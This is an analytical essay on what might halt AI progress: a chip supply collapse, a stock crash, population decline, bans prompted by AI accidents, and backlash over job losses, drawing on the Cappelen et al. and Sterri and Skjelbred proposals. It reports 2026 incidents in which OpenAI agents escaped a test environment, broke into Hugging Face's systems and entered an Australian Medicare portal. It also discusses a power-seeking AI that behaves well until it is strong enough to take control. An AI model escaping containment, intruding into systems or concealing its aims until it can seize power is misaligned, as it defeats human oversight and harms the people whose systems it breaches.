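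After a worldwide collapse, advanced chips would probably be among the last things to return. BCG and SIA count more than 120 countries in the chip trade, and more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region provides about 65% or more of world supply. For example, factories use a gas called C4F6 to etch some memory and logic chips, and a plant set up for C4F6 can't switch to another gas. Most C4F6 comes from Japan, Russia and South Korea. A society could have tractors, radios and antibiotics again for decades before it could make an AI chip. It would probably be able to make one eventually if its population and trade kept growing, but no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so we can't check this against a past case.

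### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

A financial crash doesn't destroy factories, and share prices can fall a long way without slowing AI. The Nasdaq composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for weeks. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that on 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. By 25 November that index had briefly fallen 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Chip shares fell again on 4 December. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* links that drop to a report that OpenAI's revenue had been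 flat for two months and was nearly 20% short of its target.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $230.4 billion into property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft spent less than it had planned because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, up from just over $200 billion in 2026.

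These plans could still change. Of the five companies, only Microsoft covered its spending with cash from its operations, and 52% of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one big builder to announce a cut within six months. The smaller companies that rent out AI computing are in more immediate trouble because they depend on debt. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on bonds of one of them, CoreWeave, rose to almost 18%. A company that borrowed $1 billion for chips at that rate would owe almost $180 million a year in interest while the chips quickly lost value.

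Shares fell partly because investors already expected local opposition and new state rules to delay data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction put at risk about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. Morgan Stanley moved 20% of the capacity it had forecast for 2028 to 2029, but kept its forecast of $3.4 trillion in spending over the two years, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*.

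The writer Benjamin Todd likewise argues that shares can crash without much change in investment, but that AI would improve much more slowly if investment in computing fell significantly and stayed low. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing and the stock triples every year, which means adding 200 units in the first year. If buyers instead add half that amount each year, the stock reaches 400 units after three years rather than 2,700. With tripling, it would have reached 400 in about 15 months. Better chips for the same money would soften the effect, but growth could still slow markedly even if spending stayed high by the standards of a few years earlier.

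Several historians and analysts expect a crash to leave useful infrastructure behind. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), the financial historian John Turner gives railways and the dot-com boom as examples of bubbles that lost investors money but built infrastructure quickly. In *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), the Takshashila Institution expects AI infrastructure to outlast the firms paying for it. Chips age much faster than railway tracks, so mainly the buildings and power connections would last.

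A crash could even speed up the replacement of humans by machines while AI improved more slowly. Creditors who took over a bankrupt company's data centre would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle, so firms could automate at lower cost. A recession might also give firms a reason to reorganise. AI progress could also move to other countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long run from an American crash.

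### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Population decline works on a completely different timescale. The economist Charles Jones (2020), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep a population constant without immigration. Suppose that ideas come from people, so that knowledge *A* grows at a rate proportional to population *N*, and that population shrinks at a constant rate η:

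$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha N, \qquad N = N_0 e^{-\eta t}.$$

Today's growth rate of knowledge is *g*₀ = α*N*₀. Adding up all growth from now to time *t* gives

$$A_t = A_0 \exp\left[\frac{g_0}{\eta}\left(1 - e^{-\eta t}\right)\right],$$

and as *t* increases, this approaches a ceiling of exp(*g*₀/η) times today's knowledge. There is a ceiling because a shrinking population has only a limited number of years of life ahead of it. If the population falls 1% a year, everyone who will ever live adds up to only 100 years of today's population. If knowledge now grows 1% a year, those 100 years multiply it by *e*, or about 2.7.

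| Years from now | Knowledge if population stays constant | Knowledge if population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 200 | 7.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 500 | 148 times | 2.7 times |

Jones's example uses income per person growing at 2%, which gives a ceiling of 7.4 times today's income. But evidence from several industries suggests that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and when Jones includes this, the ceiling drops to 1.9 times. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a society returns to lasting growth if it raises its birth rate soon enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy may not restore that growth.

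Hanson predicts that innovation will "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. The essay assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which grows until about 30 years from now and then shrinks. To measure how much innovation is left, Hanson asks how long a growing economy would need to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. If the economy doubles every *D* years while it grows and halves every *H* years while it shrinks, the answer is

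$$T = D \log_2\left(1 + \frac{H}{D}\right).$$

With *D* at 23.9 years and *H* at 60, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak leaves about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 58 years if the halving time is 30 years, and 92 if it is 120. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects population to grow again eventually through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish. Progress might then resume late or in a different direction, because such groups may discard much of today's culture and technology.

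One reader of Hanson's essay objects that innovation made population growth possible more than the other way round, and that better institutions could get more ideas from far fewer people. Better institutions could help, but in Jones's model they only raise the ceiling on knowledge. Suppose knowledge now grows 1% a year and population shrinks 1% a year. If institutions, or AI used as an assistant, made each person five times as inventive, the ceiling would rise from 2.7 to 148 times today's knowledge. If ideas also got harder to find at the rate Jones uses, it would rise only from 1.6 to 2.5 times.

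AI that can produce ideas without people would remove the ceiling. If the model includes *M* machine researchers, knowledge grows at the rate α(*N* + *M*). Even if *M* stayed fixed at a tenth of today's human contribution, knowledge would still grow by 0.1% a year after the people had gone. If *M* increased, growth could speed up again. The machines would also have to build and repair their own chips and power stations, or a shrinking population would have to do it for them.

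Hanson allows for this exception but thinks human-level AI will be hard to achieve in time. That looks too pessimistic now. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave a 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, decades before Hanson's pause would begin. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, adds that AI makes population forecasts unreliable. If machines did nearly all the work, people might have even fewer children because they had so much else to enjoy, or more because raising them had become easier.

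### How the causes compare

| Cause | Length of the halt | Human cost | Does progress resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices alone | Little or none | Lost savings | It need not stop |
| Lasting cut in AI investment | Years of slower progress | Lost jobs, possibly a recession | Yes, when investment recovers |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | Probably three years or more | A deep recession, and deaths if there is a war | Yes, as new factories open |
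| Nuclear war | Decades or longer | Mass death | Probably, but not certainly |
| Population decline | Centuries, starting decades from now | Living standards that stop rising | If population grows again or AI produces ideas |

The lengths in the table are rough, and the causes can combine. A blockade of Taiwan would almost certainly crash AI shares, making it harder to raise money for new factories to replace the lost ones. Population decline is the least likely cause to stop machines from replacing people, because it is slow and a shortage of workers encourages firms to buy machines.

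A halt of a few years could in principle give governments time to write rules for AI and help displaced workers. But if the halt came from the loss of Taiwan's chips, governments would be dealing with a deep recession and perhaps a war. Armies would have first claim on the remaining chips and strong reasons to hand more decisions to machines.

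## Whether an AI accident would lead to a ban

Governments could also stop AI on purpose. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) discuss a "cultural plateau", a lasting ban that keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. They want to know what would protect people for thousands of years, so countries would have to keep the ban in place.

A ban could take three forms. The mildest would allow today's systems and forbid research into stronger ones, though it would be hard to define "stronger". A stricter ban would cover all machine learning, and the strictest might outlaw programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. A taboo like the one against cloning people might also help.

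### Why racing makes a ban hard

Most decision-makers don't agree that AI threatens humanity. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that "we don't have an emergency". AI is also profitable, and it gets harder to give up as people build it into their work and daily lives. Even governments that agreed AI was dangerous might not stop developing it, because each developer keeps much of the gain from success while everyone shares the risk.

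In a small model of the problem, with invented numbers, two countries are developing AI. A country that continues gains 10 but causes expected harm *c* to each country. Each ends up with 10 − 2*c* if both continue and 0 if both stop.

| Expected harm *c* | What each country does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Continues | Both gain |
| 5 to 10 | Continues, unless an agreement holds | Both lose |
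| Above 10 | Stops, even if the other continues | Nobody develops AI |

At a harm of 8, two countries that both continue lose 6 each, so both would prefer a ban. But a country that breaks the ban alone gains 2, while the other loses 8. If an accident convinced both governments that the harm is above 10, both would stop without a treaty. In the middle range, an accident could give them something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it, but each would still be tempted to cheat.

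### Why an accident might work where argument doesn't

Cappelen and colleagues regard accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban on AI, because an accident can change minds and help governments coordinate at the same time. They suggest that governments might also ban AI after a long public debate, and give the abolition of slavery as a precedent. Rulers might ban AI to protect their own position, or AI systems themselves might persuade people to stop.

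In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives another reason to doubt that reflection would be enough. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a regulator should avoid choices that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new model may add very little risk. If every model adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who judges them one at a time could approve all of them, and after 50 models the total risk would be about 22%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal regulator would notice that each year of development makes the next harder to stop, and would at some point impose a ban. They concede that real politics may not work like this.

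An accident could lead to a ban only if AI was clearly the cause and a small change to the system did not look like an adequate fix. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. No good estimates of these probabilities exist, but made-up figures can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a minor accident is 90% likely in the next decade and has a 1% chance of causing a ban. A disaster that kills thousands is 20% likely and has a 20% chance, and one that kills millions is 2% likely and has an 80% chance. These add about 0.9, 4 and 1.6 percentage points to the probability of a ban, so the middle case adds the most.

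By this reasoning, AI safety research could make a ban less likely by preventing the accident that would have prompted it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research. Some years later, labs build a stronger system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A ban after the first disaster might have prevented the second. But preventing an accident also saves its victims and may barely affect the chance of a ban, so they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They recommend more work on accident leveraging, which means using an accident that has already happened to win support for a ban.

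### Using accidents and allowing them

Critics took the proposal to include letting accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the proposal does not support causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. Someone allows an accident in this sense when they know they could prevent it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the proposal may still make accidents more likely.

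However, people do expect a safety regulator to help. The original paper suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing models in advance, partly because licensing prevents more accidents. Vredenburgh's objection applies to a regulator who keeps safety rules lax in the hope that an accident will rally support for a ban, because that regulator is using the victims as a mere means to protect other people. A regulator who relaxes the same rules to promote economic growth isn't using anyone in this way, at least according to people who think it matters morally whether a harm is intended or only foreseen. But that regulator isn't aiming for an accident of the right size, so whether one leads to a ban is largely luck.

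Another problem is practical. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) points out that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to campaign on it convincingly. Campaigners can avoid both problems by trying to prevent accidents while also preparing for them. They can draft a treaty and line up support in advance, though trying to prevent accidents means giving up whatever extra chance of a ban lax rules would have brought.

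### Accidents that are fixable, too late or absent

Even if an accident happens, it may have no effect. If a malfunction kills a few people, companies that profit from AI can call it a technical fault and announce a repair. Sterri and Skjelbred add that an accident too serious to be explained this way could come too late to bring the technology under control. They would rather use anger over lost jobs to build support for a ban.

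Their most serious objection is that there may be no warning. A system that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take it. Small accidents would then come mainly from less capable systems, and an absence of accidents would be little evidence that the more capable ones were safe. The AI incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, since agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, but they can't prove that every dangerous system would reveal itself early.

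Vredenburgh argues that society may also lose resilience slowly, without an early accident. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks spent years reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system became fragile without visibly failing. If AI weakens hospitals, power grids and public trust in this way, the first accident large enough to cause a ban may be one that society can't survive. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing how well institutions would cope with shocks, as central banks have done with banks since 2008.

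### Three Mile Island and the American reactor market

Cappelen and colleagues cite nuclear power as a case where accidents held back a technology. As a counterexample, they mention that cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. The nuclear case is better documented than most, and it shows how easily people can mistake an accident for the cause of a decline that had already begun.

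Orders for new American reactors collapsed before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities ordered 129 reactors in the four years to 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none in the four years after that. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, find that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 124 cancelled orders out of 259, so the accident can't have caused roughly 50 of the cancellations.

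Utilities had financial reasons to cancel nuclear plants. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then around 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made plants that take many years to build far more expensive. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

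The accident still led to new safety rules, which delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive. The industry also lost credibility because it had assured the public that such an accident couldn't happen. Koomey and Hultman think these effects mattered less than the other causes combined, though they doubt that anyone can measure each cause's share exactly.

Even so, the United States never banned nuclear power. Utilities finished many of the plants they had begun, and the number of usable reactors rose until 1990. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* (Dalton, 2025) reports that two new reactors opened at an existing site in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen and colleagues are therefore right only in a narrow sense when they write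 that no American nuclear plant has been built from scratch since the accident.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the countries that kept their reactors

Chernobyl is a better test, because the world's reactor fleet was still growing quickly when the Soviet plant exploded in 1986. The world had 420 working reactors in 1989 and only 443 thirty years later, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study, finds that growth slowed most in democracies. The study estimates a shortfall of nearly 400 plants, according to Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025), but this assumes that earlier growth would otherwise have continued. American utilities had ordered no reactors in the eight years before the accident, so its own effect was probably smaller.

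Sweden provides clearer evidence that the Chernobyl accident changed people's minds, because wind and rain spread the fallout unevenly across the country. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) adjusts for earlier views on nuclear power and finds that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Green Party. Opposition to nuclear energy also grew in those areas, but Sweden still runs six reactors.

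Makarin and colleagues find that fossil-fuel interests gave more to US congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that nuclear construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Coal and gas companies could sell the electricity that nuclear plants would have supplied. AI has no rival industry of that size that would profit from a ban.

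Countries responded to the accidents very differently. The table includes responses to Fukushima, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns in 2011.

| Country | First response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987 | Closed its last reactors by 1990 |
| Germany | Shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 | Closed the last three in 2023 |
| Japan | Took all its reactors offline after Fukushima | Has restarted more than a dozen |
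| Ukraine | Halted new construction in 1990 | Lifted the halt in 1993 |
| China | Stopped approving new plants in 2011 | Resumed in 2012 and had 57 reactors by 2024 |

Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and in 2002 it had passed a law to phase out its reactors. Its government had extended their lives only months before Fukushima, so after the accident Germany mostly returned to its old plan. Ukraine suffered far more from Chernobyl than Germany did from Fukushima, but it was newly independent and badly needed the power. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reports that reactors supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity three decades after the disaster.

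These accidents seem to have led to closures mainly where organised opposition already existed and people could get electricity in other ways. None produced a worldwide ban, and countries that stopped could not make China stop. This is discouraging for AI, because one country that continues may be enough to defeat a ban. A superintelligent system in China might endanger people in Germany, which has given up nuclear power, far more than a Chinese reactor does.

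### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Biologists once stopped a line of research before it hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to take DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

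In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk, but that some experiments should stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared dangers did not appear.

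The case shows that researchers can pause without a disaster. In the two-country model's terms, the gain from continuing was small, because a biologist who waited lost some months and perhaps a first publication. The potential harm to the researchers was large, since laboratory workers would probably have been the first to catch an escaped germ. The field was also small and depended heavily on public grants, so a few funders could enforce the rules. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and stand to lose far more by waiting than the biologists did.

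The pause was also meant to be temporary. It lasted about seven months while scientists worked out how to continue safely, and within a decade companies were selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. It is a precedent for a short pause with an agreed purpose, but a poor one for a cultural plateau.

### Lawsuits and inquiries after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI was clearly the cause, which is one condition Cappelen and colleagues set for an accident to lead to a ban. But nobody died, and better-secured tests looked like an adequate remedy. On their account such an accident should rarely lead to a ban, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a deadly accident.

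California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state says the company reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count many more. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company far more.

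In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If Bonta is right, a better-run company could keep building stronger models. OpenAI's defence supports a ban more than Bonta's accusation does, because it implies that changing one company's culture won't solve the problem. For this reason, Cappelen and colleagues advise campaigners to hold the whole industry responsible.

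The European Commission has moved slowly. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and sent formal requests for information in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said that EU rules don't cover a model during testing but do apply if it gets out and affects the European market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The accident gave the Commission a case to pursue under the AI Act, whose rules were already due to take effect in August.

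In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Federal policy in the United States

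Donald Trump's position shifted somewhat over the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

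Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that large AI companies also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal and external reviews, and that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Testers were using its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the cancellation delayed public access by weeks.

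Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI. This would be close to a cultural plateau for one country. By early December Congress had not passed the bill, and neither the United States nor the European Union had paused the development of stronger models.

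### What Americans told pollsters

A lack of public support doesn't explain very well why there is no ban. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

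But the accident may not have created this support. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI down. The pollsters asked different questions, so the lower figures in 2026 don't show that concern has fallen. Reuters/Ipsos repeated one question, and the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The later poll had about 1,300 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

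Support for stopping AI altogether depends heavily on what is being proposed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of voters, including 63% of Republicans, support combining a pause with a ban on superintelligence. In a Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% continuing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

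Many Americans therefore want both a slowdown and a lead over China, and one country acting alone can't easily have both. In the two-country model, they seem to put the harm between 5 and 10, where a ban is worth having only if the other country keeps it too. Another accident might increase support for a slowdown without assuring Americans that China would also stop.

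## Whether job losses would lead people to stop automation

Sterri and Skjelbred think anger over lost work is more likely than accidents to lead to a lasting ban on research into more powerful AI. An accident at one AI company may look like that company's problem, but automation could cost people their jobs in many countries at once. Their strategy, automation leveraging, is to let automation continue until enough people have lost work or expect to lose it, and then turn their anger into support for an international ban.

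A million lost jobs would also be harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident would be. Unions already have members, money and contacts abroad, while few people campaign on AI safety. Small-business owners and employers' organisations might join unions in opposing automation if it threatened them too. These groups would not have to believe that AI could destroy humanity, because a ban meant to protect jobs would also reduce that danger.

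### Why the speed of job loss matters

Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would lead people to stop automation only if automation is fast. When many people lose their jobs together for the same obvious reason, they see a shared crisis. When the losses come slowly, some people find work in new industries and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Those who stay unemployed may blame themselves for not learning new skills.

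Suppose AI eliminates 12 million jobs in a country, and everyone who loses one needs two years to find another. If all the jobs go within a year, 12 million people are out of work at the end of that year. If the same losses are spread over 12 years, only about 2 million are out of work at any time. Paying each unemployed person $30,000 a year would cost the government $360 billion a year at the peak in the first case and about $60 billion a year in the second.

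This difference depends on there being new jobs. If AI takes those too and nobody finds work again, gradual automation also ends with 12 million people unemployed. It could then produce a large angry group as well, only later.

### The cost of letting it happen

In the short run, the strategy may mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften it, such as job protection, taxes on AI or a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain". They admit this is ethically dubious but consider it better than allowing accidents. People generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run.

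The defence that long-run gains justify the harm suits a firm that automates to produce more cheaply. It suits campaigners much less well if they oppose unemployment support so that people will suffer enough to revolt. These campaigners also want to freeze the technology, which would cut off some of the long-run gains.

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment among educated people could be dangerous. It could leave more people both able and willing to use AI for an attack. It could also bring authoritarian or fascist governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree, and raise tensions between countries, which would increase the risk of nuclear war. But Sterri and Skjelbred argue that firms have adopted AI so slowly that automation could speed up for some time before these dangers became serious.

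There is also a practical problem. People who helped speed up automation could hardly lead a workers' revolt against it, so one group would have to push automation forward while another organised the opposition. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out.

The backlash could also come too late, because a lab can build a dangerous model long before firms have put it to work. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors will stop paying for research unless AI companies sell products in the meantime, so mass automation should come before a dangerous model. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, when no widespread displacement was yet visible in the labour market. Investors have also been willing to fund a great deal of computing well ahead of revenue.

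### Borders and dependence

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that labour unrest would lead to a ban, since in the past it has mostly delayed the adoption of machines. They also point out that discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. If protests led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue it.

Cappelen and colleagues also worry that fast automation would make AI harder to remove, because people would come to depend on it sooner. They don't know whether this outweighs the extra support for a ban that fast automation would bring. The answer probably depends on how soon people revolt. A firm that dismissed its bookkeepers last year can still rehire them, but after 15 years many will have retired and few young people will have learned the work. A sudden shock might therefore leave a short period when people are angry and can still return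 to the old way of working.

### What protesters and unions have stopped

The historical record mostly supports Cappelen and colleagues, but some limits on machines have lasted much longer than others.

| Case | What people stopped | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–12 | Some textile machines | The English Midlands and North | A few years at most |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Threshing machines | Mostly southern and eastern England | Years, perhaps decades |
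| Petrol law, 1949 | Self-service at petrol stations | New Jersey | Still in force |
| Writers' contract, 2023 | Studios' use of AI in place of writers | American film and television made under the union's contract | Until May 2026, when the contract ran out |

The Luddites broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious conflict, but accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

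The Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830, were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, but a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

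Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not been more rebellious before then.

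By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots. That figure is misleadingly high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements recorded machines in only 36 of them. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, the effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

Caprettini and Voth describe this as a rapid loss of work, unlike the slow disappearance of telephone operators. But farmers had been buying threshing machines in growing numbers since about 1810, so the labourers took some 20 years to revolt. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped to start the revolt. Machines had only a third as much effect on riots in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. This fits the 12-million-job example, in which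 slow losses build up only if people have nowhere else to go. It also suggests that Sterri and Skjelbred overstate the importance of speed.

The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only a small share of them. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the areas with riots lagged for decades in adopting new technology and in patents. The 2020 article leaves this result out of its abstract and conclusions, so it deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots. Even if the riots did slow adoption in those areas, farmers elsewhere kept buying machines.

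Cappelen and colleagues mention New Jersey as an exception to their rule. They trace the state's law, which still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol, to worries about automation. But its official purpose is fire safety, and by the usual account station owners, rather than angry workers, lobbied for it after a competitor used self-service pumps to undercut their prices. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. Such laws can last because drivers have to buy petrol near where they are, so a station in Pennsylvania can't take much business from one in the middle of New Jersey. An AI company in another country, however, can serve customers anywhere.

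Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios could not treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract left open whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts, and it didn't apply to productions the union didn't cover. It ran for less than three years, so the union has to defend these limits every time it negotiates.

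The writers could stop production because AI could not yet write a good script. Under automation leveraging, people would wait until many of them had lost their jobs, and someone without a job can't strike. Unemployed people can still vote, but they need to persuade people who are still working. That may be hard even within one industry. *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), an interview study of creative workers, describes their perceptions of AI as "fractured".

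### Experiments on warnings about automation

People's reactions to warnings about job losses might be an early sign of whether the losses themselves would turn them against AI. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, telling Americans about workplace automation did not make them more supportive of policies to prepare workers for it or less hostile to globalisation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

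Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether the date of the threat matters. They warned some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no warning. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings as a group made people more concerned about unemployment, but that earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. None of the warnings changed support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, so the earliest date was about two years away.

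A much larger experiment found that warnings can change opinions, at least briefly. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among people shown no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic political statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign. Overall, almost 43% said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but only about 3% did. The effect on opinions had gone when the researchers surveyed some of the participants again around two months later.

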